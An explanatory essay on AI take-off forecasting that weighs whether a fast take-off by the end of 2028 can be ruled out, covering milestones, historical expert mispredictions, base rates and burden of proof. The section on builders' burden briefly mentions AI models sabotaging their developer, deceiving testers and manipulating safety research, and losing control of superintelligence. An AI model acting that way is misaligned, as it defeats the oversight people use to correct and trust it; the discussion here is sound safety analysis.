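# Can a fast AI take-off within a year or two be ruled out, and how should confidence in short timelines be stated?

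## What is being claimed when someone says a fast take-off could come within two years?

A take-off is the transition from AI that matches human researchers to AI that far surpasses them. It is fast if it lasts about a year or less. The proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, each round speeds up the next, and years of progress fit into months. The idea dates from around 1960, and for most of its history even people who believed in it thought the explosion was decades away. In November 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put its start in 2027. They wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would likely be able to take over AI research from people at some point that year, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down by much.

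People who disagree about whether "a fast take-off could come within two years" may disagree about the date, the speed or what "could" means, so it helps to consider each separately.

### When, and how fast

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone. "Short" here means within about five years, and "very short" within one or two. The milestone matters as much as the date, because people have different milestones in mind and these could be years apart. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including an AI with some particular capability, the moment humans drop out of AI research, a visible effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

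The classic definition of take-off speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can) to superintelligence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra points out that both ends of that interval are hard to define, and that many people now combine a short timeline with a slow take-off. They expect something called AGI within a few years, but expect it to keep economic growth at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps to add half a percentage point. This is partly a matter of definition. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it, and getting from a mild version to superintelligence takes longer.

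A forecaster can also expect a fast take-off without expecting it soon. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, does not expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and AI agents, ever to reach superintelligence. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, one that works more like the human brain, in "probably 5 to 25 years". Once that AI does anything impressive at all, Byrnes thinks superintelligence will be at most about two years away, and possibly only days, because reaching it will take very little further research.

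People disagree about whether an early date makes a fast take-off more or less likely. In the forecasting model that Lifland and colleagues use, simulated futures with early automation tend to have fast take-offs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of that model's builders, is not sure this is right, because a late breakthrough would come when there are far more computer chips and could use them all at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a related argument that a slow take-off is more likely if AI comes soon, partly because only a few companies would have to coordinate.

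### The milestones in order

The AI Futures Project, the research group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, has defined a series of milestones precisely enough to forecast. The definitions below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates, including the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | All the coding at a leading AI company. The company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. |
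| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of AI research. The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task, at least as well as top human experts. |
| Superintelligence | Virtually every cognitive task, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. |

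An Automated Coder can turn an idea for an experiment into a working experiment, but somebody still has to decide which experiments deserve the company's limited supply of chips and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project calls skill at these two tasks research taste. An AI becomes a SAR when it can code and its research taste matches that of the company's top human researcher.

The SAR test compares a team made up only of AIs with a team made up only of people. An AI could pass it while a mixed team still did better than either, so human researchers may still have something to add after a SAR arrives. A SAR also doesn't have to be good at law or medicine, which the TED-AI milestone covers. An AI meets the working test for TED-AI if, with three months of preparation and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The AI Futures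 Project describes its conversion from research skill to general skill as very rough, so its dates for TED-AI and superintelligence are less certain than its dates for coding.

### What has to happen by the end of 2028

For someone speaking in December 2026, "within two years" means by the end of 2028. A fast take-off by then needs three things:

1. AI systems take over all of AI research, and do so early enough.
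2. The automated research then speeds itself up.
3. The speed-up runs its course before the date.

The claim is true only if all three of these steps hold. The next section covers how to put a probability on that.

Most of the public argument about dates is about automation. Automation includes both coding and research taste, so evidence that AI writes nearly all of a company's code settles only part of the question. Informed people who take the prospect seriously can still think it unlikely by the deadline. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, nearly double an earlier estimate.

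If AI research is automated, progress would jump, because a company would suddenly have a vast number of tireless researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains that this jump may fade. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, progress slows after the first burst. If the AI improves faster, each advance comes sooner than the one before, which is an intelligence explosion. Forethought put the odds of an explosion from software improvements alone at about even.

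The deadline also limits what kind of take-off is possible. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds more chip factories. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. A take-off that starts and finishes by the end of 2028 therefore has to come mostly from better software. Even then, at three months per model, only about four full generations fit in a year, though Forethought notes that lighter improvements to an existing model take much less time and that AI might shorten the delays.

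For a take-off to reach superintelligence by the end of 2028, a SAR has to exist by the end of 2027 if the take-off lasts a year, or by September 2028 if it lasts three months. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence sometimes follows a SAR within a few months, but in other runs the intelligence explosion dies down and superintelligence has to wait for more chips. A SAR in the middle of 2028 could therefore lead to a take-off by the deadline or to none at all.

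### Sixty years of the argument

The classic version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow.

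Good was more careful about the date. He wrote in the same article that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2016) found that Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years, in 1962 named 1978 as the date of the explosion, and by 1970 had moved the ultraintelligent machine to around 1994, give or take ten years. These missed dates count against Good as a forecaster of timelines, but they don't test his argument about take-off, because no machine of the kind it describes existed on any of them.

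Later writers disagreed about how sudden the intelligence explosion would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects essays in which the economist Robin Hanson, who argued for gradual change, debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Foom" means a sudden explosion, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

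Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over that side of the dispute. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the world. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this slow scenario requires growth of about 19% a year for four years, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Yudkowsky replied that he expected no such warning, and that growth would stay near 5% a year until humanity abruptly came to an end.

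The main disagreement is over whether an almost-finished version of the decisive capability would be almost as useful as the finished one. People on Yudkowsky's side point to evolution, where humans became able to build far more than chimpanzees can, despite little biological difference. If machine intelligence has a similar threshold, the versions just short of it will look unimpressive, and nobody will see a gradual build-up. The two camps were somewhat closer than their slogans suggested, since Christiano still gave the fast version about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

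"Slow" turned out to be a poor word for the view that take-off will be continuous. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a continuous take-off in 2023 and estimated about three years from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Superintelligence would follow one to twelve months after AI could match professionals at nearly every cognitive task. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. The meaning of "fast" has changed too. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom's fast take-off lasted minutes to days and a take-off of several months counted as moderate, so most people who forecast a fast take-off today are forecasting a moderate one by his standard.

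The mechanism they have in mind is also less exotic than foom, the older picture in which one program rewrites its own code over and over. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts this with today's picture, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, with the AI handling coding and simple experiments first and more of the research over time. Ord doubts that this loop will end in an explosion. But people can at least observe and measure its early stages, which they couldn't do with foom.

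Predicted dates for advanced AI moved closer while that argument went on. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observed in April 2025 that even "long" timelines had become short. Toner (2025) recalls in *Rising Tide* that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, and people with long ones saw no evidence that it would come within thirty. She cites a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By comparison, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with a long timeline, and his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. People who follow AI closely have shortened their timelines, but one reader of Toner's essay objected that other people have not,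 citing a room of computational physicists who had recently laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them.

### Could, probably, will

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 30% in each of a hundred unrelated events should expect about thirty of them to happen.

Forecasts of dates need more than one number because the probability is spread over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and 7% in 2031, with the remaining 48% for later years or never. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median, the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2031.

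*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario in the field, describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 had been their mode (the single most likely year) and that their medians were somewhat later.

An 80% interval is a range of dates that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true one, usually with a 10% chance left on each side. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, with a median of mid-2032. The early end is five years before the median, and the late end is more than fifty years after it. AI forecasts are often lopsided in this way because progress can stall for decades, but a milestone still in the future cannot arrive before today. Lifland has since moved his dates earlier, but his December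 forecast shows that someone can put the median several years away and still see a one-in-ten chance of the milestone arriving much sooner.

Under these definitions, "a fast take-off could come by the end of 2028" can mean any of four claims, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim is that a fast take-off within two years is possible, meaning that nothing known rules it out and its probability is not negligible. To refute this, an opponent has to show that at least one step needed for the take-off cannot happen in time.

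Someone might also mean that a fast take-off within two years is too likely to ignore. How likely it must be depends on what is at stake and what preparation would require, and for an event on this scale a few per cent may be enough. Mowshowitz makes a similar claim about superintelligence in 2027. He thinks anyone who gives it no meaningful chance is clearly mistaken, but he also worries that some people have begun to treat it as the baseline scenario.

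The claim can also mean that a fast take-off within two years is more likely than not, a credence above 50%. Someone who believes this would be somewhat surprised if 2028 ended without one. A forecaster can believe it about one milestone but not about the next.

The strongest claim is that a fast take-off within two years is nearly certain, say 95% or more. A plain "it will happen" conveys this, and it leaves hardly any room for a step in the chain to fail. The title of Lifland and colleagues' November update includes "Will Happen in 2027", softened by "Looks Like". They forecast that a SAR in 2027 is likely and give TED-AI before 2028 a 35–65% chance.

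## What would it take to rule the event out?

To say that a fast take-off by the end of 2028 is possible is the weakest of the four claims, and the usual argument for it starts from ignorance:

1. Nobody knows which advances are still missing before AI can take over AI research, or how many there are.
2. Breakthroughs have often surprised experts shortly before they came, including experts who were working on them.
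3. So nobody can justify a credence near zero that the missing advances will arrive in the next two years.

The best-known version is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Its title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people in that room are mainly afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it arrives.

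Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, Winograd scores unexpectedly jumped, though not as far as 80%.

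This is a fair test for anyone who rules out a take-off by the end of 2028. If they know enough to exclude that, they should be able to list many smaller things AI also won't do by then. But Yudkowsky was addressing people who were confident about decades. He wrote that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon", so his essay supports the argument less firmly for two years than for ten.

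### How low is "ruled out"?

Evidence about the future never reduces a credence to zero, so "ruled out" has to mean a credence below some threshold, and 1% is a reasonable one.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over AI research early enough, a 50% chance that the research then speeds itself up, and a 50% chance that the speed-up then finishes by the end of 2028. The chance of the whole chain is

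0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

All three numbers are illustrative. If a sceptic accepts the 40% for automation and the 50% for self-acceleration, the chance of finishing in time has to be below 5% for the total to drop below 1%. The sceptic must therefore be more than 95% sure that AI won't reach superintelligence by the deadline, given that it has taken over AI research early enough and progress is accelerating.

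It is easier to rule the event out by doubting every step moderately than by being nearly certain that one particular step will fail. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 20% chance gets 0.8% for the whole chain, which is below the threshold, and 20% is not an extreme opinion about any of them.

The multiplication only works if each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People who estimate the steps separately will often get a total that is too low, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard for AI. If it is easy, the steps have chances of 70%, 80% and 80%. If it is hard, they have chances of 10%, 20% and 20%. The averages are again 40%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 10%. But the whole chain has a 45% chance in the easy case and a 0.4% chance in the hard one, so the correct total is about 23%.

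Timing can instead lower the estimate. If most of the 40% is for automation close to the latest date that still counts, the take-off will have little time left to finish, and the 50% for finishing is too high.

### An unknown number of missing advances

The first step of the chain is where ignorance about breakthroughs matters most. One simple way to model it is to suppose that breakthroughs of the necessary size arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The expected number in two years is then 0.4. For random arrivals, the chance of no breakthrough at all in that time is e^(−0.4), or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one. The chances of at least two and at least three are

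1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4) = 6%

1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2) = 0.8%.

| Advances still missing | Chance that all arrive within two years | Chance that all arrive within one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 33% | 18% |
| Two | 6% | 2% |
| Three | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| One, two or three, equally likely | 13% | 7% |

A forecaster could rule out the arrival of all the missing advances within two years if they knew that three were missing. Without knowing whether the number is one, two or three, they have to average the cases, which gives a 13% chance that all the missing advances arrive in that time. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case where only one is missing.

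Removing this effect takes a lot of confidence. Someone who is 90% sure that three advances are missing, and puts the other 10% on only one, would still give the event a 4% chance. To get below 1%, they would have to be more than 99% sure that three are missing.

The rate of 0.2 a year is also invented, and a lower rate would reduce all of these probabilities. If one, two and three missing advances are equally likely, the total probability over two years falls below 1% once breakthroughs come less often than about once in 67 years. That seems very slow for a field with so many people and so much money, but it depends on what counts as a breakthrough, and there is no agreed list.

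The table also gives only the chances that the advances arrive. Research would still have to speed itself up afterwards. A breakthrough in December 2028 would come too late to matter, so the one-year column is probably the better guide. On the other hand, the table assumes that at least one advance is missing, which some researchers doubt.

When events arrive at random, the expected wait also stays the same right up until one arrives. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, you expect to need twenty rolls, and just before the roll that produces the 1, you still expect to need twenty more. That estimate is reasonable, and more careful thinking would not have told you that the 1 was about to come up. Whether real breakthroughs arrive this way is partly a historical question.

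### The historical surprises, checked

Yudkowsky's first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Wilbur himself recalled the remark in a 1908 speech, which Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes. In another account, he said "a thousand years". The remark sounds more like discouragement than a forecast, since it came after a bad season at Kitty Hawk, where the brothers' new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated.

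It didn't last, either. In October 1903, two months before the first powered flight and after the Wrights' rival Samuel Langley had failed, Wilbur Wright wrote to his fellow experimenter Octave Chanute that "it seems to be our turn to throw now" (Wright, 1903). The people who still had no idea were outsiders. The *New York Times* suggested in an editorial that year that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years.

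Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Yudkowsky thinks Rutherford was judging the future by the tools of the day, when physicists split atoms laboriously by firing particles at them. A post on the physics blog Backreaction, *Advent calendar #23* (2011), defends him by saying he meant proton beams, which are a hopeless source of power. It also cites historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and played the idea down because he feared a terrible weapon.

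That defence is only partly convincing. A footnote to *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) quotes a biography in which Rutherford goes further and says that people are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. If Jenkin is right, though, Rutherford was hiding what he expected, which is a different problem from failing to expect it.

Soon after reading about Rutherford's speech in the newspaper, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep reacting by itself. Szilard did not know of any such element. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. The colleagues he told were unenthusiastic, which was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1934.

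Yudkowsky's strongest-sounding case is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and who built the first one three years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, tells the story behind the number. Fermi had answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

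Fermi gave that estimate a few weeks after hearing about nuclear fission, before anyone had done the relevant experiment. According to the US Department of Energy's history *Leo Szilard*, separate experiments by Fermi and Szilard had confirmed by March 1939 that fission releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this one happening doesn't prove that Fermi's judgement was bad. Yudkowsky, who says he didn't keep the citation, adds that a year later Fermi thought nuclear power was fifty years away, if it was possible at all.

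Herbert Anderson, who worked on the first reactor, dates its chain reaction to 2 December 1942. We can use that date to work out how long before the reaction each expert failed to warn of it.

| Expert | Prediction | Event | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilbur Wright, August 1901 | Flight is fifty years away | Powered flight, December 1903 | 2 years 4 months |
| Rutherford, September 1933 | Power from atoms is "moonshine" | Chain reaction, December 1942 | 9 years 3 months |
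| Fermi, early 1939 | 10% chance of a chain reaction | Chain reaction, December 1942 | Almost 4 years |

If these men had said only "not within the next two years", all of them would have been right, though Wright by just four months. The cases are good evidence against confident predictions about decades, but weaker evidence that nobody can rule something out for two years.

Szilard's experience is a better example of a last-minute surprise. He had believed in the chain reaction more than anyone, but by the end of 1938 he had given up on it. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. Early in January he learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium, and he saw at once that it might be the element he had been looking for.

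But the reactor took nearly four more years to build. So the missing insight can come with almost no warning, while building the machine takes long enough for people to notice. How reassuring this is about AI depends on how long it takes to turn a new idea into a working system. Training a leading model takes only about three months, but the tools also have to improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes for anything the whole field can do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five years, which sounded right to him, although he didn't know the respondents' credentials.

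Yudkowsky draws another lesson from the Wrights and Fermi: the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else has older and poorer information. This lesson seems to hold up better. Someone outside the leading project can't conclude much from not seeing how to make the breakthrough. One commenter, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, agreed that a laboratory could in principle be hiding a strong AI, but replied that the lack of visible evidence still counts a little against it.

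### Are the cases just picked for surprise?

People rarely tell stories about experts who correctly said that something was fifty years away. A fair sample would include them and the people who predicted breakthroughs far too early.

Some predictions about early flight also expected progress too soon. In a later letter to Chanute, Wright recalled that three aviation enthusiasts had predicted that somebody in France would surpass the brothers' flights within three months. Two years had passed without that happening. I. J. Good's dates for the ultraintelligent machine belong in the same sample, since they passed without one being built.

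Yudkowsky knows that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He answers that being far from a breakthrough and being close to it feel the same to almost everyone, so the feeling is no guide to the date. This is plausible, but establishing it would take more than a few anecdotes, which show only that experts are sometimes wrong when they say "not within two years". Measuring how reliable such statements are would require a long list of them, collected before anyone knew the outcomes. If 99.5% turned out to be right, such statements would be good enough to rule events out at the 1% level.

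### Seventy years of the same argument

People could have made the argument from ignorance in any year since AI research began in 1956. In 1966, for example, nobody knew which advances were missing either. In October 2017, a MetaFilter commenter discussing the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive.

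This objection is a good one, and its strength can be estimated. There have been 35 two-year periods since 1956. If the chance of a take-off had been 10% in each, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. So ignorance alone can't justify 10% now, because it would have justified 10% in every earlier period too, and that estimate would almost certainly have been wrong. With a 1% chance in each period, the chance of seeing no take-off is about 70%, which is consistent with the record.

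Tom Davidson (2021) works out a more careful version of this calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He considers what someone should expect if they knew how much effort had gone into AI since 1956, and that nobody had built AGI, but knew nothing about how the technology worked or how close AGI was. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

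Davidson starts with a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance. If each year of research counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the start of 2020, which gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, which is too high because ambitious projects almost never succeed that quickly.

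He therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower starting chance, which he calls 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n/v),

where v controls how quickly failure brings the chance down (a smaller v means faster). Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1. He gets N from rough comparisons, including a list of 11 major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years. He thinks these comparisons are all fairly weak and that someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

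By the start of 2027 there will have been 71 failures, so the formula gives 1/371 for 2027 and about 0.5% for 2027 and 2028 together. With N = 100 the two-year figure is 1.2%, and with N = 1,000 it is 0.2%. A base rate that only counts years is therefore close to the threshold for ruling something out, and usually below it.

Counting years may be the wrong way to measure effort, since a year of AI research now involves far more people and computing power than a year in the 1960s. When Davidson instead counted attempts by growth in researchers' total working time or in computing power, the chance of AGI by 2036 was two to four times higher. If the same factor applies to the next two years, the base rate is about 1–2%. After combining the methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

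Two of Davidson's results bear on the objection. The long failure to build AGI is weak evidence, because 71 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/371, or by about a fifth. To get a much lower number, someone must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the simpler model, because they allow for the possibility that only one step is left. The table of missing advances also leaves that possibility open.

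A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson defends the method by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a broad spread of possible dates, and that the choice of inputs drives the results. This is probably right, but it means that the inputs, which are mostly guesses, need to be justified.

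Davidson warned that his figures for the next few years were too high, because the method ignored how far the AI systems of 2021 fell short of AGI. The method still ignores how good AI is, and AI has changed a great deal since 2021. A forecaster should start from a base rate of 1–2% for AGI, and less for a take-off, before considering AI's current abilities or its progress since 2021. If the right number is now 10% or 40%, the reason must be something that changed between 1966 and 2026.

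### How much does "possible" tell you?

We learn little about how likely a fast take-off is from the claim that nobody can rule it out, because the claim is equally true of an event with a 2% chance and one with a 90% chance. It is also true of many things that nobody prepares for. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of alien invasions, for which the space industry has no alarm.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* rejects the idea that every remote possibility is worth worrying about if it might kill us. Rabi's reply to Fermi worked because Fermi had put the probability at 10%. If Fermi had said one in a billion, he could reasonably have gone back to work.

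Ignorance about missing advances also makes it hard to be sure that a take-off will happen. In the random-arrival example, even if only one advance is missing, there is a 67% chance that it won't come within two years. Someone who uses that example to argue that a take-off is possible needs evidence about how many advances are missing and how quickly AI research is moving before treating a take-off as the expected outcome. People disagree about which side has to provide that evidence.

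## Who bears the burden of proof?

Whoever has the burden of proof must supply the argument or evidence, and if they can't, the other side's position stands. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so jurors who are unsure acquit. Nobody can yet prove much about a fast take-off, so the conclusion people reach often depends on where they put the burden. Some put it on anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion, and others put it on the companies building the technology. Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities, think neither side should win by default.

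### Should forecasters have to show the mechanism?

In a January 2018 series called "Singularity Skepticism" on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that those who predict an intelligence explosion should bear the burden of proof. ("Singularity" is an older name for the point at which machine intelligence rapidly outpaces human intelligence.) He was disputing I. J. Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion.

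*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten's opening post, argues that machine intelligence won't grow at an infinite rate, since almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows even faster than exponentially. That leaves ordinary exponential growth, which doesn't have to be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Even rapid exponential growth can have modest effects. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, improving roughly ten-billion-fold, while human life changed much more gradually.

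Felten's main example is chess. From the 1980s onwards, the computing power and the algorithms behind chess programs both improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. Suppose that designing machines is like this, so that a machine's skill at improving its successor rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If I is intelligence and k is a constant, then

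rate of improvement = k × log(I).

If intelligence rises from 10 to 10,000 on some scale, log(I) rises from 1 to 4. The machine is 1,000 times as intelligent, but it improves its successors only four times as fast. Over a time T, intelligence grows roughly like T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line, so self-improvement in this model doesn't lead to an explosion.

Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but added that "we can't know for sure". He concluded that because this is a real possibility, people who predict an explosion have the burden of explaining why the feedback would be strong enough.

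The chess example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of about 316 to 1. If a player's Elo rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and perhaps it is, but it isn't obvious whether skill at designing AI should be measured on a scale like Elo or one like the odds.

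His conclusion about the burden of proof still holds, because Good wrote "unquestionably" without giving the argument it needed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint about more recent work. He argues that the prediction of rapid self-improvement depends on growth assumptions without enough support, and that its leading philosophical defenders haven't overcome the case for scepticism.

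But a prediction can lack support and still be true. If Felten and Thorstad are right, nobody has justified the claim that an explosion *will* happen, but on Felten's own account it is unknown whether one *could*. A sceptic who is 99% sure that there will be no take-off by the end of 2028 is also making a strong claim, and pointing out that the proposed mechanism is unproven doesn't justify that much confidence. It seems fairest for the burden of proof to grow with the confidence of the claim, whichever side makes it.

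### Should builders have to show that it is safe?

Drug companies have to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before they sell it, and patients don't have to prove that it is dangerous. Many people want the same rule for AI because the harm might be impossible to undo. A company that delays a system unnecessarily loses time and money, but if it builds a superintelligent system and loses control of it, there may be no chance to try again.

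At least one of the leading companies accepts much of this in principle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that at each level of capability, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its systems won't lead to catastrophe. If it is merely plausible that a model could sabotage its developer, the argument can rest largely on the model's limited abilities. As the danger gets harder to rule out, the developer needs evidence from monitoring, from restrictions on what the model can access, and from tests of whether the model deceives people. Once AI systems do much of the safety research, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, because the AI might have manipulated it.

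These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic does commit to delaying development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if it has a highly capable model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to get one.

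Anthropic both bears the burden of proof and judges whether it has met it, because its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether its own risk assessment is good enough. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good assessment looks like, and would prefer outside bodies to decide.

This rule, too, is of very little use for predicting what will happen. If a company fails to show that its next model is safe, that may be a good reason not to build the model, but it doesn't make a take-off by 2028 any more likely.

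### Does anyone need the burden at all?

Unlike a jury, which has to return a verdict, a forecaster can give a probability, such as 12%. A Bayesian starts with a credence and revises it as evidence comes in, so neither side's position stands by default, and the only questions are what credence to start with and how far the evidence should move it.

A credence is easiest to revise when stated as odds. A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Updating on evidence means multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if a take-off is coming than if it isn't. If AI companies report that AI has sped up their research, and such reports are ten times as likely with a take-off by 2028 as without one, the odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%.

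Turned around, the same rule gives the strength of evidence that each kind of claim needs.

| Claim about a fast take-off by the end of 2028 | Credence | Evidence needed, starting from 1% | Evidence needed, starting from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too likely to ignore | 10% | 11 times likelier if true | 2 times |
| As likely as not | 50% | 99 times | 19 times |
| Nearly certain | 95% | 1,881 times | 361 times |

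The 1% is roughly the base rate Davidson's method would give someone who knew nothing about today's AI, and the 10% is an illustrative threshold for "too likely to ignore". By Bayes' rule, going from 1% to "nearly certain" takes about 170 times as much evidence as going from 1% to "too likely to ignore", so Felten's instinct was right about very confident predictions.

The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Someone might start with a 30% probability of a fast take-off because AI already does so much research. To get below 1%, they would need evidence that is more than 42 times as likely if no take-off is coming as it is if one is coming.

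The Bayesian answer leaves room for the old dispute, because people can argue about the starting credence instead of the burden of proof. It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. If a company's announcement, an outside review of its data and a blog post about the review all rest on the same measurements, multiplying the odds by a separate factor for each counts those measurements three times.

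Another problem is how much weight to give insiders. In early November 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and many forecasters moved their dates earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that this had surprised them, since people inside the companies had been saying loudly that what they knew made them expect short timelines. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who made a big revision was probably right to make it, but must have made a mistake earlier.

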